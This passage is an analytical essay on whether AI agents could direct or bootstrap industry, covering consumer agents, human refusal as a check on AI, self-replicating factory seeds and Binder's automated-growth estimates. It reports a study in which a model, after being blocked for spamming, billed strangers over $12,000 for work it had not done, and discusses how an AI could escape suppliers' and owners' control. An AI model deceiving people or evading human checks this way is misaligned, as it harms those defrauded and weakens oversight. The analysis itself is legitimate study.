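Consumer agents avoid the problems of money and legal identity by using their owners' accounts. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

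If each of those 10 million users spent $100 a month through Muse, the agent's choices would affect $12 billion of sales a year. That would be a small share of consumer spending, but the manufacturers competing for it would care a lot about which products the agent recommended. Each user could reject a purchase, but few would notice a slight bias toward one brand.

Agents can also hire people. Amazon's Mechanical Turk has let programs post small online tasks for human workers since 2005. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, extends the idea to errands and other physical jobs. These services supply workers for short jobs, but a factory needs a workforce that stays together for years, which requires an employer and a place to work.

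### Who can refuse

Directing existing industry largely answers the transfer claim, because suppliers and employees already have the know-how. It only partly answers the time claim. Existing plants can start on an order as soon as they have spare capacity, but adding capacity requires building new plants, with the usual lead times. It doesn't answer the control claim, because anyone who fills an order can also refuse it.

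A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because nobody would be watching the shop floor. Service providers can refuse on a larger scale. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After service providers blocked one model for sending too much email, it billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices, and none of the seven models earned anything in 72 hours.

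Governments can block even a rich and competent buyer, as they have by using export controls to keep SMIC from buying EUV machines. Courts can freeze a company's assets or hold its directors responsible. InternetUA reported that an associate professor of industrial economics at KTH in Stockholm asked who would be to blame if a customer of the AI-run café got food poisoning. Andon Labs settled a similar question at its San Francisco shop by formally employing all the workers itself, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone.

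Large orders are also easy to notice. The Texas grid operator knows how much power data centre developers have requested, and TSMC discusses capacity with big customers years ahead. A buyer large enough to redirect an industry would raise prices, as Binder expects, and other customers would soon want to know why prices had risen.

### Does dependence keep people in control?

An AI system that needs people may not have to obey them. Autocrats depend on soldiers and tax collectors but can still command them, because each is afraid to refuse alone. A shop depends on its clerks as a group but can replace any one of them. If large numbers of office workers moved into manual jobs, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, each manual worker would be easier to replace.

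Competition could weaken the owners' control too. A factory owner can always overrule an AI manager, but if the AI's decisions are usually better, owners who often overrule it will lose business to rivals who don't, and approval could become a formality. Another commenter on Lee's essay worried about people who, without being tricked or forced, ask an AI system for something powerful and don't understand what they receive. No one would have a reason to refuse until the harm appeared.

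Binder makes a political version of the argument. Governments have had to give some attention to their citizens because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people. Binder is describing full automation, though. While AI systems still rely on people for physical work, a general strike would stop production, so workers would keep some power. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to end as robots take over that work.

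People can also come to depend on AI. Like Fogbank's makers, managers who left every decision to AI might lose their skills through lack of practice. Their legal right to switch the system off would then be less useful, because production would suffer if they used it. Andon Market is far from that point. Its clerk says, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and he could probably open tomorrow without Luna. Running a steelworks without its AI would be much harder if the last human managers had retired ten years earlier.

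## Can an industrial economy be started from a small seed?

Suppliers can refuse an AI system's orders, so a system that wanted to do without them would need its own industry. Whether capable agents could rebuild capital quickly depends on how small the first set of machines, or seed, can be and still make everything a second set needs. Engineers have mostly studied this question for the Moon, where every tonne of imports is expensive.

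### Von Neumann's machine

People used to argue that no machine could copy itself. It would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this in the 1940s. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a machine with three parts and a blueprint:

1. A constructor, A, builds whatever the blueprint describes.
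2. A copier, B, duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it.
3. A controller, C, has B copy the blueprint and A build from it, then gives the new machine its own copy.

If the blueprint describes A, B and C, the result is a second complete machine. The blueprint doesn't need to describe itself, because B copies it as it stands. Cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy.

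Von Neumann pictured his self-replicating machine in a "sea" of spare parts, picking them up until it found the right one. Freitas and Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) cites an estimate that the machine would have needed at least 32,000 parts. Nobody has built it, though Stevens designed a simulated version with 59,504 parts, of which 49,152 were memory.

The idea's weakness is that somebody else supplies the parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. The report therefore proposed four stages of increasing difficulty.

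| Stage | What the robot receives | What it has to make |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parts and subassemblies | A copy of itself that can make another copy |
| B | More kinds of parts | Useful products as well |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | Every part, including those of the machines that make parts |
| D | Ore and soil | The metals, alloys and chemicals too |

Knowledge helps at every stage, but stages C and D also require a machine for each process.

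### Closure

Closure is the share of a productive system's parts and materials that it can make for itself. NASA applied the idea to energy and information as well as matter. A factory has energy closure if it can generate all the power it needs, and information closure if it can run itself without outside direction. AI contributes most directly to information closure.

Closing the gaps in matter is harder, because each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r further kinds. The complete list then has

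1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000/(1 − r)

kinds of part. If r is 0.5 the list ends at 2,000, and if r is 0.95 it ends at 20,000. If r is 1 or more, it never ends.

The list of machines needed to make other machines must be finite, because existing factories came from other factories. Freitas and Merkle treat the factories of the United States as proof that full closure, the ability of a system to make all its own parts, is possible. The world economy is a safer example, since the United States imports many parts. They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore and coal and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. But for full closure, the plant would also have to make its own presses and furnaces. Nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could make every machine in the set.

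### Ten doublings at 95 percent

Suppose a 100-tonne seed can make 95 percent of its own mass, so each copy needs 5 tonnes of imports. If every factory makes one copy per round, there are 2ⁿ factories after n rounds. With closure c, the total imports in tonnes are

100 × (1 − c) × (2ⁿ − 1).

| Closure | Imports per copy | Imports for the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
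| 95% | 5 tonnes | 2,560 tonnes | 5,115 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 512 tonnes | 1,023 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 51 tonnes | 102 tonnes |

Imports stay at 5 percent of each new factory, but the imported tonnage doubles every round. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) puts launch costs at about $10,000 per kilogram to low orbit, and landing one kilogram on the Moon requires four kilograms in orbit. At those prices, which date from around 2012, imports would cost $200 million for the first copy and about $205 billion for all ten doublings.

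### The last few percent

Some of the missing materials are rare. The amount of soil a factory has to process to get enough of an element, per kilogram of new factory, is

R = O/(E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the process recovers. Suppose a lunar factory is 10 percent aluminium and 1 percent copper. The soil in NASA's data is 6.8 percent aluminium, so with 93 percent recovery the factory needs 1.6 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so the factory needs about 750 kilograms.

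NASA did this calculation for three possible lists of ingredients. For each list, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product gave at least 90 percent closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms of soil for the list with only 18 elements, and 1,631 and 2,984 kilograms for the two more varied lists. Ores on Earth are much richer, but they come from many separate mines.

Other missing parts are light but take heavy equipment to make. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", and microchips usually top the list. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chipmaking machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Ball bearings are also on the list because they need hard steel and extremely precise grinding. Reagents are another problem. NASA's factory would use hydrofluoric acid to extract metals, but lunar soil contains little fluorine, so the factory would have to recycle nearly all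 the fluorine it uses.

A factory cannot make up for parts it is unable to produce by making more of the easy ones. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that extra steel cannot replace missing electronics or motors, so a factory that can make 95 percent of its own components by mass may be unable to make a single working robot.

One solution is to simplify the design. The engineer Alex Ellery, who counts tools as well as parts in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, has proposed building the electronics from vacuum tubes, which don't need a chip plant. Vacuum tubes might be enough to control a drill, but a leading AI processor has more than 100 billion transistors, so a factory that relied on tubes would have to run its AI elsewhere, on chips that someone else had made.

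### Two plans for the Moon

| | NASA's 1980 summer study | Metzger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mass landed | 100 tonnes | 12 tonnes, or 41 for faster growth |
| Schedule | A year to unpack, then a year per copy | About 20 years, over six generations of machines |
| Imports | None in principle, but 5–10 percent as the cheaper option | Complete electronics at first, then only chips, then nothing |
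| Human help | None, remote control or a resident crew | Remote operators on Earth until the robots can work alone |
| Result | A factory that doubles every year | 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots |

In NASA's plan, robots melt the soil into paving slabs and assemble a factory 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. The factory would draw about 1.7 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the design, call its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The equipment list includes about 3 tonnes for making electronics, but the total leaves out this mass. A single EUV lithography machine like TSMC's weighs more than the entire seed, although a lunar factory could make do with much simpler chips.

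The study's best-known estimate is that output could exceed 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, about as much as all human industry at the time. This assumes that all the factories work together on each new one, so that a thousand factories finish the next in a thousandth of the time one would take. NASA's table gives only 13 million tons if each factory builds its own copy. The larger estimate leaves out the minimum time needed for steps that must happen in sequence, such as letting a slab cool, which extra factories can't shorten proportionally.

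According to Freitas and Merkle, the idea was attractive because machinery that copied itself would be much faster. An earlier NASA group had calculated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, while self-copying machinery would take less than 20 years. NASA's next leadership did not fund the work.

Metzger and colleagues would start with 7.7 tonnes of machines that could not copy themselves, rather than a complete seed. These machines would make a cruder second generation, 2.5 times as heavy because of its poor alloys, and each later generation would improve on the last. Lunar factories would make 90 percent of the third generation's electronics and all of the sixth's. The researchers put these percentages into the model as targets, so its results are not evidence that anyone could meet them. The model does show that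 launches would soon become unaffordable if chips always had to come from Earth.

The plan also needs printers that make 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but commercial ones managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that slower speed, a generation could take ten years, though casting some of the parts would help. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators. It also relies on the prediction that, after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, where ASML needs thousands of suppliers to make them.

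### What people have built

The best-known attempt is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. Early models could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Owners bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembled the machine by hand. RepRap spread quickly because the parts it couldn't print were cheap and easy to order.

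The Global Village Construction Set is closer to a seed economy. Marcin Jakubowski's group, Open Source Ecology, set out to publish designs for 50 machines that a small community could build and repair, including a tractor, a brick press and an induction furnace. By the mid-2010s it had prototyped only about a dozen. Builders still buy steel, hydraulic parts and electronics. The slow progress may have more to do with the group's small budget than with any limit on how many of its own parts such a set of machines could make.

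Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary described a Japanese plant that the machine-tool company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and finishes one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, so the line could make several times as many a year if it ran day and night and had the parts and the orders.

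UBTECH advertises the plant as robots building robots. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that so far the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. Even if they did all the assembly, that would meet only NASA's stage A. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Lego robots in laboratories that had already copied themselves at about this level, from ready-made pieces.

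### Living cells

Full closure is possible in nature. Cyanobacteria are photosynthetic bacteria that make all their own parts from light, water, air and dissolved minerals, and their numbers can double within hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the reproduction rate of fruit flies to suggest how fast industry might one day grow if robots could copy themselves as quickly. It adds that evolution cannot produce infrastructure that brings a short-term loss but speeds up growth later. Engineers can build such infrastructure, so biological growth rates may not be the upper limit for industry.

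Fruit flies are a poor example of closure, though. They grow quickly because yeast and rotting fruit supply amino acids and vitamins that they cannot make. People likewise need vitamin C from their food. Cyanobacteria don't need such nutrients, but they use only a small set of common elements, which water carries to them. Even they would struggle on the Moon, because dry cells are about half carbon and lunar soil contains only 104 parts per million of it. At NASA's recovery rate, a kilogram of dry cells would take more than five tonnes of soil.

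A cell also only has to make more cells. It cannot smelt iron or wind a generator, and nobody knows how to make a cell that would grow into a machine that could. Cells are good evidence that no law of nature prevents a small system from copying itself from raw materials, but they are much weaker evidence about how small an economy based on steel and silicon could be.

### When the missing parts are for sale

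On Earth, a seed does not have to be complete, because it can import what it lacks. John Hughes did not have to ship a whole economy to Donetsk, and Tesla's Shanghai factory imported most of its parts at first. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) expects machine industry in space to develop the same way, importing high-value parts at first and making more of them as it grows. If it has no chip plant, it can import chips, and the lack of a plant then matters only as far as chips are expensive or suppliers have few to spare.

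If outside suppliers can provide M tonnes a year and imports are a share s of each new factory, the industry can add at most M/s tonnes of machinery a year. With 1,000 tonnes of imports, that is 20,000 tonnes if imports are 5 percent of each factory (95 percent closure) and 100,000 if they are 1 percent (99 percent closure). Growth can be exponential until it reaches this ceiling. After that, annual additions can rise only if the suppliers expand or the factories make more of their own parts. For an AI company with willing suppliers, the smallest possible seed therefore matters much less than how fast the whole economy, including its chip plants, can expand. Damon Binder's estimates of that speed, which Forethought discusses in an interview, start from the whole economy.

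A minimal seed matters for a system whose suppliers might cut it off. At 95 percent closure, the firms that provide the other 5 percent could still stop its growth. It could try to buy a stockpile first. The 5,115 tonnes needed for ten doublings would fit in one small cargo ship, with no launch costs on Earth. But the factories would also need replacements for worn parts, and the eleventh doubling alone would take another 5,120 tonnes.

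## How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses government statistics to estimate how fast a whole economy could grow without human workers. He assumes that robots and AI systems can do every job in industry and that no other technology improves. He finds that such an economy could double its physical output in about a year, compared with decades for the present economy.

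### Input-output tables

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting include electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder recounts that he was within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast these wear out. The latest detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Their entries are in dollars, but they follow physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours fairly closely.

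John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production. The calculation is easiest with a single good that serves as both material and equipment:

1. Making one unit uses up a = 0.5 units as material, which leaves 0.5.
2. Making one unit a year takes b = 0.8 units of equipment.
3. Equipment wears out at a rate of d = 0.08 a year, so replacing it takes 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 units.
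4. That leaves 0.436 units a year to add to a stock of 0.8, so the stock grows at 0.436/0.8 = 0.545 a year.

In general,

g = (1 − a)/b − d.

At a growth rate of 0.545 a year, output doubles in 0.69/0.545, or 1.3 years. Real economies grow far more slowly, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital. Firms also have little reason to build factories they could not staff.

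New equipment doesn't work on the day someone pays for it. If it takes L years to come into use, the economy will have grown by a factor of e^(gL) in the meantime, so the wait has the same effect as multiplying b by e^(gL). With a half-year lag,

g = 0.5/(0.8 × e^(0.5g)) − 0.08.

Because g is on both sides of the equation, we solve for it by repeated substitution. Substituting 0.545 on the right gives 0.40, substituting 0.40 gives 0.43, and the answer settles at about 0.43. Longer lags slow growth further, though each extra year reduces it by less than the one before.

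| Lag for all new equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 1.3 years |
| 6 months | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| 5 years | 0.18 | 3.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.12 | 6.0 years |

With 400 goods, a, b and d become tables, A, B and D, and the equation without lags is

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The maximum growth rate is the g at which some mix of industries can all grow at the same pace. That mix is very different from today's. In Binder's solution, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of American output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Robots take only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

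### From free labour to a doubling every two years

Binder first assumes that workers cost nothing, then adds one cost at a time. The table compares factories running their current hours with factories running around the clock except for maintenance.

| Costs included | Growth rate, present hours | Growth rate, around the clock | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
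| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Labour costs have little effect on the growth rate. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, since it needs no sleep, and that one AI server can do the thinking for 130 workers. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate with round-the-clock operation, before counting the other costs, falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which still means doubling every year and a half.

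Metals wouldn't limit growth much either. Average copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and faster growth would push miners to even poorer deposits. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building a capital stock five times today's would take more oil than is left to recover.

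The table's energy assumptions may be too optimistic. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage replacing fossil fuels, at costs projected for 2030, Binder's model gives a growth rate of 0.45 a year before any lags, well below the table's 0.70. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. In a later essay, he estimates that the doubling time without fossil fuels is closer to two years than one.

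Binder assumes an average lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The last row depends on how people weigh present consumption against future growth, which he treats as very uncertain. The rate would be 0.32 if people reinvested a little over half of what they could.

The method isn't specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and present working hours. He distrusts the data for Ireland and Britain, but among the other countries the rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The American rate on this basis is 0.54, equal to the average.

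### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how long the shift to that mix would take.

A simple model treats the automated sector as a separate economy that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of GDP each year as a gift. If the gift is 13 percent of GDP, about what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in around five years. If it is only 0.1 percent, doubling takes around twelve years. Cutting the gift to less than a hundredth of its size adds only about seven years because the automated sector grows exponentially.

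The detailed version has 71 industries and keeps consumption at today's level or higher. Machinery and metals double within months because their present output is so small compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a great deal of capital. With lags and realistic saving, electricity takes about four to five years to double. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

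The number of robots grows from almost zero to more than 20 million by about the fourth year. Overall production takes several years to double. Tearing down surplus buildings for parts would save at most a few months, since much of the surplus is housing.

These estimates assume a single planner who has perfect information, makes the best possible choices, and has robots that can do any job from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same machine tools, which would slow growth. Binder notes that the estimates are also biased downwards in one respect, because the economy will probably have shifted some way towards automated industry by the time full automation is possible.

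### Would the doublings get shorter?

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to direct human workers first, with robot factories coming later. They measure growth by the number of robots in the world, which most recently took six years to double. With today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, they expect a doubling time of roughly a year.

They reach this estimate in two ways. American manufacturing's physical capital is worth about twice the value the sector adds each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or less if AI ran the factories better. The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but new robot factories would cost much more than the floor space robot makers use now, which brings the estimate back to about a year. The match with Binder's estimate is weaker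 support than it looks, because Binder was one of the people who suggested the first method to them.

They then expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. From other industries' records of how costs fall with experience, they guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that three months each, and the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds

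3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years.

After 15 doublings, there would be about 33,000 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling every 11 days. No real process could follow this series to the end, and small errors in the assumed rate of learning would change the dates a lot. A reader of Forethought's note also doubted that the experience curves of human industries would apply to more intelligent systems.

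Binder gets shorter doubling times in a different way. In the third part of the series, he assumes factories can change their methods to suit cheap labour, without new inventions. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers but less machinery than a modern one, so if robots are cheap, the old design may allow faster growth. Factories could also do without offices and canteens, and use flimsier equipment that wears out sooner. In the fourth part, he imagines solar panels built to last one year instead of 25. With storage and long power lines, in about ten days they could generate as much energy as it took to make them.

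| Step | Doubling time | Basis | What is speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots today | 6 years | The number of robots in the world | Nothing |
| Full automation, 2017 methods | About 1 year | Input-output tables | Full automation |
| Methods changed to suit cheap labour | 4–8 months | Current and older American methods | How well the old methods would fit together, and how flimsy equipment can be |
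| Solar power built for fast growth | Weeks | Estimates of the energy in each part | Solar cells that nobody makes at scale, and whether other industries could keep up |
| Nanotechnology | Days or weeks | How fast insects and rats breed | The machines themselves |

For the third row, Binder used the AI model Claude's estimates of how much engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment. These estimates are not based on measurements. For the fourth row, he acknowledges that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

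The nanotechnology row is the most speculative by far. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind very small machines that could build a wide range of structures, and argue that small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, but both, like bacteria, can only make more of themselves.

### Where the know-how comes from

Binder assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. These workers can do every job that people did in the 2017 tables, including those of the metallurgist and the chip engineer, so he is assuming the know-how in dispute. If robots needed five years of trial and error to make good pen steel, as Taiyuan did, the model would not include that delay. The results are therefore relevant to the time claim but are not evidence about the transfer claim. They don't address the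 control claim either, because no owner in the model refuses to sell.

Construction times like today's could slow an automated economy a great deal without holding it to today's growth rate. In the one-good example, the economy still doubles in six years even with a ten-year wait for every piece of equipment.

It is less clear how short the waits would be. Binder counts the time it takes to make something but not the time spent in the queue to buy it. The third part of the series therefore counts a large transformer as three months of work, although buyers now wait two to three years. Leaving out the queue is reasonable once the transformer factories have expanded, but buyers would still face it during the first few years.

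### A single missing part

Even in a table of 400 industries, each industry is a broad average. The steel in a pen tip is a tiny part of the metals industry, so the table would look almost the same if nobody could make that steel. Readers of Binder's series raised the same problem with advanced chips, doubting that money alone could quickly enlarge an industry with such long lead times.

Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could start making them earlier and in larger numbers. By the lag formula, if the economy grows at 0.59 a year and chips take two years longer to make than other equipment, their effective cost rises by a factor of e^(0.59 × 2), or about 3.3. If chips were 1 percent of all capital, they would count as about 3 percent, which the economy could easily provide.

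The economy can grow this fast only if chipmakers can expand quickly. If every robot needs an advanced chip, robot output can't outgrow chip output for long, however fast industries grow on average. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* estimates that ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year and notes that its specialized suppliers have limits too. However, the paper assumes that AI does the engineering without humanoid robots, whereas Binder assumes plenty of robots. Another reader suggested that production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up.

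Binder conceded that a chip bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector" of his model. But coarser data don't always exaggerate growth. With around-the-clock staffing, the model gives a growth rate of 0.71 a year when it uses 71 industries and 0.79 when it uses 398. Still, neither version has a separate row for EUV machines, the kind of detail that would settle whether chips would limit growth.

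### Why most economists expect much less

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give one of the main reasons in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where they argue that "weak links" tame the growth explosion. If production needs many different tasks, the ones that improve slowly limit growth, however good machines become at the others.

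Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less by 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. They conclude that most growth comes from giving machines new tasks. This suggests that partial automation will disappoint, but also that automating the last tasks would matter enormously.

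Binder argues that if one task in 20 resisted automation, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is right if anyone can do the remaining task. But if the task takes as much skill as hanging a sapphire crystal from a greased thread, most of the freed workers would need years of training, and the transfer claim again becomes relevant, for people as well as machines.

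He thinks slow adoption would delay fast growth by a few years at most, which he calls a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all this work. That may be true of a forecast for the century, but a few years would matter a lot to a government deciding how to respond.

He thinks regulation could slow the build-out but hardly stop it, because a state that banned the robots would watch its neighbours get rich, and sooner or later some country would allow them. He underrates how few places make some of the essential equipment. Export controls have kept EUV machines away from China, a large and determined buyer, for years.

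Another reader asked who would want so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which is only a little over three doublings. After that, growth could continue at the same pace only if people wanted new things or a different kind of buyer emerged, such as governments in an arms race.

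People who take AI seriously also disagree with each other about how fast the economy could grow. Binder criticizes a Nobel laureate's forecast of about 1 percent of extra GDP over a decade because it more or less holds AI at its 2023 level. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts a large acceleration in science and technology, but its growth forecasts are still orders of magnitude below those of the explosive-growth theorists.

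Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that it may not, but calls that a question about technology, not economics. Input-output tables can't settle it. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder by Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, likewise writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

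### What a two-year lead would be worth

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. If two countries start with equal industries and one automates two years before the other, the leader's output will be 2^(2/T) times the other's, where T is the doubling time in years.

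| Doubling time | Leader's output compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 1.2 years | 3.2 times |
| 2.2 years | 1.9 times |

Binder uses the fourfold figure. If the rival then grows equally fast, the ratio stays the same while the absolute gap keeps widening. A country that began with twice the industry of the early starter would be behind by a factor of two instead of four. A difference in saving could matter as much as a head start. At a maximum growth rate of 0.80 a year, a country that reinvested everything would take only two years to reach about twice the output of one that reinvested half.

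These ratios apply once growth is at full speed. In Binder's transition model, electricity supply can't double in the first two years, so after two years the leader would have less than twice as much electricity as its rival. It could already have several times as much machinery, which might matter more for making weapons. Binder also points out that an automated arms industry doesn't need a large population, so a small country could outproduce a much bigger one.

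In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill suggest that, militarily, having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological lead. That doesn't follow from Binder's model, which holds technology fixed, so a leader with twice the industry gets twice as many of the same drones. More drones alone might still decide a long war. But a leader that imported its chips or lithography machines could keep growing at this pace only while its suppliers kept selling to it.
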